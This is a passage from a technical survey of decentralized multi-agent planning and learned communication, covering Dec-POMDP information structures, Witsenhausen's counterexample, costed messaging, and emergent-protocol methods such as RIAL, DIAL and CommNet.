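The delay *d* can grow as fast as the logarithm of the horizon, but no faster, without changing the order of the cost.

Finding a team optimum is harder because the planner must choose the best combination of rules for all the agents at once at each step. Liu and Zhang proved that this single choice is NP-hard even with two agents. The expected reward is linear in each agent's rule when the others stay fixed, but it can have several peaks when the rules change together. A search that improves one rule at a time may therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

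They identified three kinds of structure that make the choice tractable:

- **Turn-taking.** Only one agent at a time can affect the state, the other agents don't share their actions, and the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action.
- **Nested information.** The agents can be put in an order in which each one knows everything that the agents before it know.
- **Separate parts.** Each agent has its own part of the state, its own sensor and its own term in the reward, and the coordinator's beliefs about the parts are independent.

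Information is nested under full sharing and one-way delay. The two patterns defined by who controls the state qualify through turn-taking if the reward splits into one term per agent. A team with one-step delay qualifies only if its problem splits into separate parts.

The load's reward does not split, because a lift earns reward only if both robots lift, so with one-step delay in both directions the load fits none of the three. If robot 1's readings reach robot 2 without delay, the information is nested. Robot 1 then has no private information, so the planner can try each of its five actions and find robot 2's best response to each reading separately. If robot 2 had ten possible readings, this would take 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 evaluations, compared with 5¹¹, or about 49 million, for trying every combination. With only two readings per robot, a planner can try all 625 pairs of rules even when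 the delay runs both ways, but the problem becomes hard as private information grows.

### A lower bound that lost its support

Golowich and colleagues also showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no planner for observable POMDPs can be much faster than their quasi-polynomial one. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. It states that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. A substantially faster planner for observable POMDPs would make it possible to solve 3-SAT in less time than that.

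OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, with an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) put at roughly exp(*n*/√(log *n*)). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October. The lower bound for planning is therefore no longer supported, and a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs is again possible.

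However, the refutation does not provide such a planner. The proof turns a fast planner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but not the reverse. The conversion is still valid, so a slightly weaker assumption about 3-SAT would probably give a slightly weaker bound. The new algorithm also has no practical use, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. The PSPACE-hardness results do not rely on the hypothesis, so a team still needs both sharing and informative observations.

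The newest planner also runs in quasi-polynomial time, but it makes a weaker assumption about the sensors. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only that some method of guessing the state from one observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state. A camera that cannot tell two states apart has γ = 0, but a random guess between the two is right half the time. The best guessing probability is also easy to compute, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard, as Dobson and colleagues proved. Their planner is for a single agent, so it extends directly only to teams that share everything. Their paper, from November 2026, still cites the lower bound that depended on the refuted hypothesis.

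### Does sharing reduce the experience needed?

Liu and Zhang's results bound samples and computation together, so it is hard to tell which of the two sharing helps with. Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, study samples alone. They draw a task's information structure as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every later variable that directly depends on it. An arrow from a variable to an action means the agent knows that variable when it acts.

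Altabaa and Yang then delete all the arrows into actions and look for the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that separates past observations from future ones. The values of this set summarise everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. They proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed that depends on how many values the set can take. In a Dec-POMDP the set is the hidden state, so the latched load has four values however long the task lasts.

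Since the arrows into actions are gone, this number does not depend on what each agent knows when it acts. It is four whether or not the robots have a radio. By this measure, sharing information helps mainly with computation rather than with the amount of experience required.

The bound requires observations informative enough to keep small estimation errors from growing, and a learning algorithm that sees everything on which any agent bases an action. Liu and Zhang also point out that the algorithm behind the bound must solve computationally intractable problems as intermediate steps. A silent team's task may therefore take few samples to learn but still be computationally infeasible.

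### Learning without sharing

Some teams can learn efficiently without a communication channel if the agents affect one another only through the reward. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, May 2026) studies tasks with decoupled dynamics, where each agent has its own sensor and its own part of the state, which only its own actions can change. Examples include transmitters that share a radio frequency and robots that navigate separately towards a joint goal. The latched load also has this form, since each latch belongs to one robot.

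In their algorithm, each agent sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. It repeats four steps:

1. It follows its current policy for many episodes, with occasional random actions.
2. It estimates from its own records how one short window of recent history leads to the next, and what reward follows.
3. It calculates the value of each action after each window.
4. It shifts its policy part of the way towards the best actions.

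Agents move only part of the way to a new policy because, if they all switched fully at once, they could keep reacting to one another's changes without settling. Decoupling also reduces the moving target problem, because a teammate's policy change affects an agent's rewards but not how the agent's own state responds to its actions. With a shared reward, any gain one agent makes by changing its policy is also a gain for the team, so the improvements add up until no agent can make another.

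The number of samples and the amount of computation needed are both quasi-polynomial, and neither grows exponentially with the number of agents. Liu and Zhang's bound does grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it covers tasks in which agents can affect one another's states.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also make quite different assumptions about the sensors. They require beliefs to converge at every step instead of assuming observability, so states must change randomly enough and observations must be noisy enough. Every observation must also have some minimum probability in every state. Perfect sensors violate this condition, and Jordan and Kamgarpour suggest that agents could add a little random noise to their readings. The agents' policies must also keep visiting the histories that matter for improvement, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which tasks guarantee this.

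The algorithm finds an equilibrium, which may be far from the team optimum. With the latched load, silent robots could settle on never lifting without violating the guarantee, even if the penalty for a failed lift is small enough that they would do better by sometimes trying.

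## What if agents must also learn what to share?

The designer decides in advance who shares what, and when, in the sharing patterns that Liu and Zhang analysed. But if sending a radio message uses limited resources, agents have to decide for themselves whether it is worth sending. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) added this decision to the Dec-POMDP model in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* and studied when agents can make it well with a feasible amount of computation and experience.

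### A communication move and a control move

Each step of their model runs as follows:

1. **Baseline sharing.** Each agent makes its observation, and a fixed pattern of sharing delivers some information for free.
2. **Communication move.** Each agent chooses which of its private observations and past actions to send to everyone. The team pays a cost that depends on what they send.
3. **Control move.** Each agent chooses an ordinary action, and the team receives its reward.

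The team tries to maximise its total reward minus the total penalty for its messages. Agents send items from their own history, not invented codes, and everyone can see which items an agent chose to send. An agent with ten private items has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections.

Consider again the load whose latches each flip with probability 1/10 between steps. The sensors are perfect, and the baseline delivers each reading one step late. The robots average 0.18 points per step with the baseline alone, and 0.25 if they also send every new reading at once. Now let each immediate message cost 0.03 points. Sending everything earns 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, which is barely better than sending nothing. The robots do better if they use the old readings to decide who should send:

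| Latches one step ago | Who sends its new reading | Average reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | Both robots | 0.81 − 0.06 = 0.75 |
| One open, one shut | The robot whose latch was shut | 0.085 − 0.03 = 0.055 |
| Both shut | Neither | 0 |

This plan averages 0.215 points per step. In the middle row, the main obstacle is the latch that was shut. If it has opened, each robot lifts when its own latch is open, and the robots succeed nine times in ten.

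### Who knows what the others knew

Whether a planner can find such a plan efficiently depends on the information structure. To classify structures, control theorists treat each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker, so two robots acting for ten steps count as twenty. One decision-maker influences another if its choice can affect what the other observes or receives.

An information structure is quasi-classical if every decision-maker knows everything known by those who influenced it. The structure is strictly quasi-classical if every decision-maker also knows what those who influenced it did. All other structures are non-classical.

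Suppose robot 1 can flip the latch on robot 2's side. If the robots share nothing, robot 2's reading depends on robot 1's action, which depended on a reading robot 2 never sees, so the structure is non-classical. If all readings reach both robots one step late, robot 2 knows what robot 1 had seen by the time robot 2's own sensor detects the flip, so the structure is quasi-classical.

A quasi-classical team may share little. Two silent robots in the original task have a quasi-classical structure because neither can affect the latches, and so neither influences the other.

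Liu and colleagues classify a problem by its baseline sharing alone. They leave out the optional messages because deciding which ones to send is part of the solution.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that a non-classical structure can make even a problem with only two decisions difficult. Two controllers who cannot talk to each other try to bring a number close to zero. The first sees the number exactly and can shift it, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the shift. The second sees the shifted number with random noise added, and can then subtract any amount without penalty. The team's total penalty also includes the square of whatever remains.

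When a single controller faces this kind of problem, the best rule is linear: it multiplies the observation by a constant and perhaps adds another. With two controllers, linear rules are not always best. In one example where they are not, the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the penalty for a shift is 0.04 times its square. The best pair of linear rules then has an average total penalty of 0.96.

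Now suppose the first controller moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. These shifts have an average cost of 0.40. The two positions are so far apart that the second controller can almost always identify the correct one despite the noise and subtract it. This leaves almost nothing, so the total cost is about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules.

The controllers have no communication channel, but the first controller's action has sent the second a one-bit message. Conveying private information through a choice of action is called signalling. The action now both changes the state and gives the second controller information about it.

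Signalling makes the best policies hard to find because a code is useful only if both sides use it. Witsenhausen proved that if either controller follows a linear rule, a linear rule is also best for the other. A search that starts from linear rules and improves one controller at a time will therefore never find the two-position code. Witsenhausen also proved that a best pair of rules exists, but he did not find it, and researchers were still finding better numerical solutions in 2017. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete.

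The difficulty disappears if the second controller also learns the original number, which makes the structure quasi-classical. The first controller can then do nothing, the second can subtract the whole number, and the cost is zero.

### Where optional messages leave or create hardness

Liu and colleagues proved that an optional channel does not offer the same remedy for every non-classical problem. Finding even a nearly optimal plan for these problems is PSPACE-hard in general, although their proof uses a team whose pooled observations meet the observability condition.

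Like Liu and Zhang's proof that observability alone is not enough, this proof gives one agent a difficult POMDP and its teammates better sensors. Here the teammates could send what they see, but any message subtracts a full point from the reward, and the POMDP can earn at most half a point in total. No good plan includes a message, so the channel does not repair the information structure.

A quasi-classical baseline avoids this problem, but the optional messages can still spoil the structure, for instance through the decision about what to send. Suppose each robot with the flipping latches sends its new reading only if its latch has changed. The other robot can then treat silence as "no change", so both always know the state of both latches. They send 0.2 messages per step on average and earn 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.244 points, more than the 0.215 from the earlier plan. Silence is informative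 because it depends on what the robot has privately seen.

This rule is easy to find for two robots, but finding the best rule is NP-hard in general. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, two agents must each send one of two old readings. Either reading is enough to earn the full reward, but the cost depends on which pair they choose and on a private signal each agent has received. Minimising the cost requires finding the best pair of rules for turning private signals into choices. This is the team decision problem, which is NP-hard even when each agent has only two choices.

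To avoid it, Liu and colleagues require agents to decide what to send from common information alone. An agent can still send a private reading, but it can't use that reading to decide whether to send it. They consider this restriction reasonable because private information can still reach the other agents. However, it rules out the plan in which silence means "no change", and lowers the robots' score by about 0.03 points per step.

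Agents can also encode information in an action that has no physical effect. Suppose a robot can turn left or right on the spot without affecting the load. If its teammate later learns which way it turned, the robot can use the turn to report a reading. In the proof, agents must share such actions, and the objective depends on those actions and the agents' private signals. The planner again faces a team decision problem, so the task is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that agents neither remember nor share actions that cannot affect the state. This assumption adds no restriction when every action affects the state.

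The remaining condition is that, for each agent, the combined observations of all the other agents must distinguish any two beliefs about the state. Without this condition, the problem can be PSPACE-hard even with a quasi-classical baseline. The proof reuses the difficult POMDP and the messages penalized too heavily to be worth sending. Agent 1 has to solve the POMDP and shares everything it sees and does. Agent 2 sees the exact state but controls only one irrelevant part of it, which agent 1 cannot detect.

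Agent 2 never influences agent 1, so the structure is quasi-classical even though agent 1 has no information about what agent 2 observes. If agent 1 could detect agent 2's actions, a quasi-classical baseline would have to give agent 1 all of agent 2's information without agent 2 having to communicate it.

The two robots do not meet this condition because each one's sensor reveals nothing about the other's latch. Adding a third robot with a blurred view of both latches would be enough to meet it.

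### Turning one step into two

When a problem meets all these conditions, Liu and colleagues convert it into an ordinary Dec-POMDP with twice as many steps, in which sending a message is an action. On odd steps the agents choose what to send, the state stays the same, and the reward is minus the cost of the messages. On even steps they choose their usual actions and receive the usual reward.

The converted problem is still quasi-classical, for three reasons. Agents choose their messages based on common information, which everyone who acts later also has. If an ordinary action changes the state, some teammate can detect the effect, so under the baseline the acting agent must already share what it knew. If an action does not change the state, agents do not share it, so it still cannot influence anyone.

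Liu and Zhang's planner also requires that the correct belief about the state not depend on the agents' earlier policies. Suppose only robot 1 can change the latches, and it shares its readings immediately but never reports its actions. Robot 2 then has to know robot 1's policy to work out what has happened to the latches.

Liu and colleagues solve this by adding the missing actions to the common information. This doesn't change the best achievable reward, because robot 2 knows what robot 1 knew and both follow a plan agreed in advance, so robot 2 could have worked out the actions itself. When the robots carry out the plan, they reconstruct only the actions in the history that actually occurred, which takes polynomial time. The structure is now strictly quasi-classical, and under the conditions above, common information determines the belief. The same step works for teams without optional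 messages, so it extends Liu and Zhang's results to problems that their planner could not handle.

### What the guarantees cover

The planner comes within ε of the best possible result in time polynomial in the number of states S, the horizon, 1/ε and

(OA)^(*C*γ⁻⁴ log(S/ε))

As before, O counts joint observations, but A now includes communication moves. If some readings take *d* steps to arrive, the exponent grows by 2*d*. When the agents start without a model, a similar bound applies to both their computation and the experience they need, with an extra factor that depends on the permitted chance of failure. All these bounds are quasi-polynomial for a fixed γ and a fixed or slowly growing delay.

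The guarantees cover eight baseline patterns. Four of them, including the one-step delay, appear in Liu and Zhang's work. In the other four, agents share their readings but withhold their actions or share them two steps late. In all eight, every reading eventually becomes common information, which keeps the number of private histories from growing too large.

Longer delays also increase the number of possible communication actions. If two robots each hold ten unshared readings and can send any subset of them, they have about a million joint choices at each step.

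The algorithm is meant to find the team optimum, so the control moves still need turn-taking, nested information or separate parts. The communication moves don't need this structure because agents choose their messages from common information. The planner can therefore compare joint message choices directly, without searching through rules for using private readings.

### Two small experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on two standard problems. In Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and must choose which door to open. In Grid3x3, two agents try to meet on a grid of nine cells. The baseline was a one-step delay, and the message cost was proportional to the amount of information sent. They trained each team with 20 random seeds and compared it with a team that had no extra sharing and one that shared everything for free. The table gives the average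 total reward after message costs:

| Task and horizon | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger, 4 steps | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Dectiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 6 steps | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Grid3x3, 8 steps | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
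| Grid3x3, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Lowering the penalty for sending messages raised scores in both tasks. With a penalty of 0.1, the Grid3x3 teams earned the same before and after penalties were subtracted, so they had learned to send nothing. With a penalty of 0.01, they earned 1.25 over ten steps before penalties and lost 0.22 of it for sending messages.

Liu and colleagues conclude that communication raises the team's reward and makes learning more efficient. The full-sharing results on Grid3x3 don't fit this conclusion. With free sharing, the average score fell from 0.48 over four steps to 0.15 over ten, well below the score with no extra sharing. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable reward, because agents can ignore it. A longer task cannot lower it either. The experiment scaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a team could follow its four-step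 plan and then do anything without losing reward. The algorithm must therefore have found poor policies for these teams. One possible reason is that more sharing increases the number of distinct shared histories a learner must handle.

### When is a message worth paying for?

Agents can report everything if sending messages carries no penalty. A penalty makes choosing what to send a separate decision problem, and the best choice depends on what the team could achieve without messages.

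Suppose Witsenhausen's first controller could send the original number to the second at a cost of 0.50. The rest of the task would then add no cost, so the total would be 0.50. Controllers that know only linear rules, with a total cost of 0.96, should use this channel, but controllers that have found the two-position code, with a total cost of 0.40, should not. The controllers therefore need a good solution without the channel before they can tell whether it is worth using, and finding that solution is the hard problem the channel was supposed to remove.

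## How do learning algorithms arrive at a message protocol?

The agents in Liu and colleagues' model send items from their own history, so every message has a meaning from the start. In most experiments, however, the designer supplies only meaningless symbols, and the agents have to learn a protocol, which consists of the sender's mapping from what it knows to messages and the receiver's mapping from messages to actions. Neither agent gains by learning its part first, because messages help only when the sender chooses them well and the receiver acts on them.

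### Why a code is hard to find

Suppose a load is in one of *k* places, all equally likely. Robot 1 sees the place and sends one of *k* messages. Robot 2 sees only the message and goes to one of the places, and the team earns 1 point if the load is there. Each robot has *k*^*k* possible fixed rules, so there are *k*^(2*k*) protocols. A perfect protocol uses a different message for each place. There are *k*! such codes, and robot 2 has exactly one correct way to read each.

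| Places, messages and actions | Protocols | Perfect protocols | Share that is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 729 | 6 | about 1 in 122 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 24 | about 1 in 2,731 |
| 8 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 40,320 | about 1 in 7 billion |

A learning algorithm doesn't draw protocols at random, so the rarity of perfect ones matters less when each small improvement earns more reward. At the start of learning, small changes may not earn more. If robot 1 sends messages at random and robot 2 ignores them, every message and every response earns 1/*k* on average, so neither robot can do better by changing alone.

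A chance difference in how robot 2 responds to the messages can break the tie. With two places, say robot 2 happens to go left 55 per cent of the time after message A and 45 per cent after message B. When the load is on the left, robot 1 then earns 0.55 points on average by sending A and 0.45 by sending B. If robot 1 learns to prefer A in that case, robot 2 has more reason to go left after A, which strengthens the link between A and left.

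Learning can also stop before the code has a separate message for each place. With three places, robot 1 might send A for "left" and B for both "middle" and "right", while robot 2 goes left after A and to the middle after anything else. They score 2/3, and neither can improve on this by changing only its own behavior.

In some tasks, agents never improve on a weak code. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if one action is clearly best without messages, a listener should ignore messages that are close to random. In the latched load example, suppose robot 2's latch is open and robot 1 lifts whenever its own latch is open. Robot 2 should lift unless the chance that robot 1's latch is open falls below one quarter. That chance starts at one half, so robot 2 should act on a message meaning "shut" only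 if such messages are right more than three times in four. Until they are that accurate, robot 1 gets no extra reward for improving them.

### Trial and error, or a gradient through the channel

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues compared two ways to learn a protocol. Both use neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights.

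Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as another kind of action. An agent's network takes in its observation, the incoming message, its own last action and message, and a memory of earlier steps. It outputs an estimated value for each ordinary action and each message, so five actions and four messages need nine outputs instead of one for each of the twenty possible pairs. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values, and occasionally picks at random. Q-learning then adjusts the network's weights so that the estimates fit the rewards better.

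The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the agents' networks during training:

1. The sender's network outputs a number instead of a symbol.
2. The training program adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The receiver's network takes this number as an input and estimates the value of each action.
4. Once the reward is known, the program calculates the error in the receiver's estimate and its gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. It traces the gradient back through the receiver's network and the message into the sender's network, and adjusts the weights of both.
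5. After training, the sender sends only one bit, which is 1 if its number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, so training pushes the numbers towards the extremes and little is lost when the sender rounds them.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a small game. Each of two agents sees a random bit, agent 1 sends a one-bit message, and agent 2 chooses between two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both bits and the action. Before the agents share a code, the average reward for every message is 0, so a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the receiver's untrained weights already make its estimates depend slightly on the message, so the gradient shows which way the message should have moved in each round. This direction depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the corrections do not cancel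 out.

Another test of the two methods was a version of a well-known riddle. Three or four prisoners sit in separate cells, and each day the warden takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees how the last visitor left the switch, can flip it, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The announcement earns 1 point if true and loses 1 if false. The switch is a one-bit channel to the next visitor. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

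With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found the best policy within 5,000 episodes. One bit is enough, because a prisoner who enters after the second day only needs to know whether one or two prisoners have already been there. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the prisoners used copies of a single network (parameter sharing). RIAL with separate networks did no better than prisoners without a switch. In another task, each agent had to convey a handwritten digit in four one-bit messages. RIAL failed, but DIAL learned a binary code for the digits.

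DIAL requires centralised training because one program needs access to both networks. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively turns several agents into one. RIAL agents can train separately, each using only its own experience.

### Averaging, gating and attention

In the same year, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, passed gradients between any number of agents with a design called CommNet. Each agent's network first turns its observation into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. In each round of communication, agent *j* receives the average of the other agents' hidden states and combines it with its own:

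*c*ⱼ = (sum of the other agents' *h*) / (J − 1)

new *h*ⱼ = *f*(*h*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ)

Here J is the number of agents and *f* is a small network that they all share. After the last round, each agent's hidden state determines its action. An average doesn't depend on the order of the messages and works for any number of senders, so agents can join or leave during a task. In one test, five agents were drawn from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different lever while knowing only its own identity number. They covered 94 per cent of the levers, whereas random choices would cover 67 per cent.

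However, an average can hide who sent what. If three teammates each send 1 for an open latch and 0 for a shut one, and one latch is shut, the receiver gets 2/3 and cannot tell whose latch it is unless the messages also encode the sender. Averaging in irrelevant messages also dilutes important ones. In a traffic task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the cars' messages were close to zero. They suggest this may be because "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand".

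With gating, each agent learns when to send a message, which addresses the problem of the irrelevant messages. Attention addresses the dilution by having the network score each incoming message and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) lists IC3Net as a method that uses gating and TarMAC as one that uses attention.

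Later designs combined the two. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes GA-Comm, which first drops some links between agents and then weights the rest, and MAGIC, which can choose new links between rounds. Both need a central node that exchanges messages with every agent at every step, even after training. Other methods let agents talk only to those within range and relay information over repeated rounds, so after three rounds an agent can have information from three links away. Of the eleven methods whose test conditions the survey lists, only one was tested with lost messages.

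### What newer methods add

The task reward is a weak guide to what a message should contain. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) attributes this to sparse and noisy rewards, which make it hard to tell how much an individual message contributed. The paper also describes learned protocols as brittle and says they often take a lot of experience to establish.

Several methods add a training objective specifically for messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) keeps centralised training and adds a term that favours messages that reduce agents' uncertainty about their future observations. *HiComm* (2026) trains its messages through the gradient of the surrounding algorithm and adds a term for information gain. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) uses several rounds of messages and a trained function that selects the links between agents.

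In two other recent papers, agents learn without a central trainer. In *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), each agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and learns its messages under the same objective. The agent then improves its policy on sequences of events that the model predicts. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) also removes the shared task reward, to study which symbols agents come to share when their visual systems differ.

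### Rewarding informative messages and responsive listening

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues added two extra training goals for agents that train independently, as in RIAL. One was for the speaker and one for the listener, so that either could start using the channel before the other did.

The speaker's goal favours messages that vary between situations but stay fairly predictable within each one. A speaker conveys nothing if it always sends A, or if it picks A or B at random. A speaker that sends A in half of all situations and B in the other half conveys one bit. Training went badly when the goal pushed for complete predictability, so Eccles and colleagues set a target that left some randomness in each situation.

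The listener's training objective favours actions that depend on the messages. A copy of the listener's network receives blanks in place of messages and learns to predict the listener's average behaviour. If messages A and B are equally common, and the listener lifts with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, the copy predicts 0.5. The listener is rewarded for the difference between its own probabilities and the copy's prediction.

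They tested these goals on two tasks, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first task, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure in one of four tunnels but never reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. The table shows the share of runs that beat what agents achieve without a channel:

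| Extra training goal | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Responsive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Informative messages | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The goals only get the agents to use the channel. They do not specify what the agents should communicate, and most behaviour that satisfies them is useless for the task. Once the agents are using the channel, the task reward can shape the protocol, but the resulting protocol is often incomplete. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so when it was elsewhere, its partner had to search the other tunnels.

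Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, but none of the 50 digit-sum runs succeeded. The message that most influences a given listener doesn't depend on the digit the speaker sees, so this reward doesn't encourage the speaker to report it.

### Is discovery really the obstacle?

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether agents fail because they cannot work out a shared code. Two simulated robot arms held a bar. Only one arm knew which of four targets applied, and it could send one of four symbols at each decision. With a hand-written sender, the other arm learned what the symbols meant and the pair succeeded in 94 per cent of trials. When the sender also had to learn, success fell to 56 per cent, which was not reliably better than with no messages.

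Chauhan and Bera then copied the weights from the runs with the hand-written sender, so that the receiver already responded to symbols, and trained a new sender. Success rose to 86 per cent. The channel could therefore carry a good code, and further training did not destroy that code. They conclude from this that the learning algorithm had failed to discover one.

The copied weights also included the arms' movement skills, and these runs had twice as much training in total. The arms with the hand-written sender had learned to move within the normal training budget, so the difficulty of learning to move cannot alone explain the failure. But Chauhan and Bera did not test whether agents starting from scratch would find a code with longer training, and they used only one family of learning algorithms.

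Chauhan and Bera's results don't reproduce the 2016 ranking. In the same task, a version of RIAL reached 69 per cent, while two methods that pass gradients through the channel reached 56 and 49 per cent. In an easier task, where every method found a useful code, the extra goals of Eccles and colleagues reached 93 per cent, slightly below the 98 per cent of Chauhan and Bera's method. Helping agents discover a code may be of little use when they can find one without help.

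Agents from separate runs also could not communicate with one another. In the easier task, pairs that had trained together succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but a sender and a receiver from different runs succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. In the signalling game, two perfect codes can differ only in which symbol stands for which place, so renaming the symbols would remove the mismatch completely. In Chauhan and Bera's experiments, the best renaming they could construct left at least 77 per cent of the gap in success rates. The learned symbols carried a mixture of information, including where the goal was and which way the receiver should steer.

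### Messages that nobody uses

Messages can look meaningful without affecting any agent's behavior. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on one-step games. Each agent saw both agents' payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. Unlike agents in a Dec-POMDP, they had partly conflicting interests. One agent's messages clearly predicted its next action, and researchers often take this as a sign of communication.

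Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The agents' original messages still predicted their own actions almost as well. The measure used is zero when messages give no information about the sender's next action. In games with two actions per agent, it was 0.202 with normal delivery and 0.198 with random replacement.

The correlation came from the design of the network. A single network produced both the actions and the messages, and its last layer had to separate situations by the best action. Anything calculated from that layer therefore tended to reflect the action. Even an untrained message output scored 0.171. With separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028.

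To test directly whether messages influenced the receiver, Lowe and colleagues changed only the message and compared the receiver's action probabilities. The message made almost no difference in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games. The receiver could already predict the sender's action from the payoffs, so it learned little from the messages.

Weaker tests can mislead. Cutting the channel after training may lower the score even if the messages were useless, because neural networks often perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. But if both agents see the same obstacle, the classifier can predict from the sender's message that the receiver will turn, even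 if the receiver ignores the message.

Changing the messages avoids this problem. In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues replaced every message from the finder with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the finder's partner then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101, so the partner was responding to the symbol.

### Agents that share neither weights nor gradients

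Robots from different manufacturers may share no neural network and have no central trainer. RIAL can still work in principle, because each agent learns the value of its own messages from the reward. In *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024) studied agents with separate networks for actions and messages, and found that the message network may never learn. Robot 1's message affects only robot 2's estimates, so if no gradient can pass from robot 2 to robot 1, the weights that produce the message never change.

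One approach is to feed each agent's message into its own action network as well as those of the other agents. The agent's error then produces a gradient for its message network, while the training program blocks gradients through incoming messages. A message that helps a robot choose its own action will usually contain information about what that robot has seen, and another robot can learn to interpret it.

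Pina and colleagues compared independent agents with and without messages in a game where four agents chase two prey and lose points when an agent attempts a capture alone. The agents reached positive scores only with messages. Larger action networks did not help the agents without messages, so extra computing capacity does not explain the gain. Messages made almost no difference in a combat task that agents could learn without them.

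The remedy trains a message to be useful to its sender, but the receiver may need different information. The finder in Treasure Hunt cannot collect the treasure itself, so it may have little need to encode the exact location to choose its own actions.

### What message passing cannot express

No learning algorithm can find a protocol that the agents' neural network cannot represent. Morris and colleagues showed that this limits many common designs, including CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC, when agents share weights. If two agents have the same observations and equivalent positions in the communication network, they produce the same output. Two identical robots that meet in a corridor therefore cannot agree that one should go left and the other right, however many messages they exchange.

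These designs also can't distinguish some communication networks from others. For example, six agents with identical observations could be arranged in one ring of six or two separate rings of three. In both cases, every agent receives identical messages from its two neighbours in each round. All six hidden states therefore stay identical to one another, and the agents can't tell which arrangement they are in.

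One remedy is to include a unique identity number in each agent's observation, as Foerster and colleagues did when their agents shared a network. Another is to add random numbers to the observation. Morris and colleagues proved that with either addition, message-passing networks can approximate any rule that treats the agents alike, and can also assign different actions to identical agents.

A rule that a network can represent isn't necessarily easy to learn. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign ten identity numbers to ten agents, and the network must learn to handle all of them. Random numbers slow learning because they carry no information about the task. In a standard pursuit task, CommNet's success rate fell from 88 to 48 per cent when random numbers made up a quarter of each observation, and to 19 per cent when they made up three quarters.

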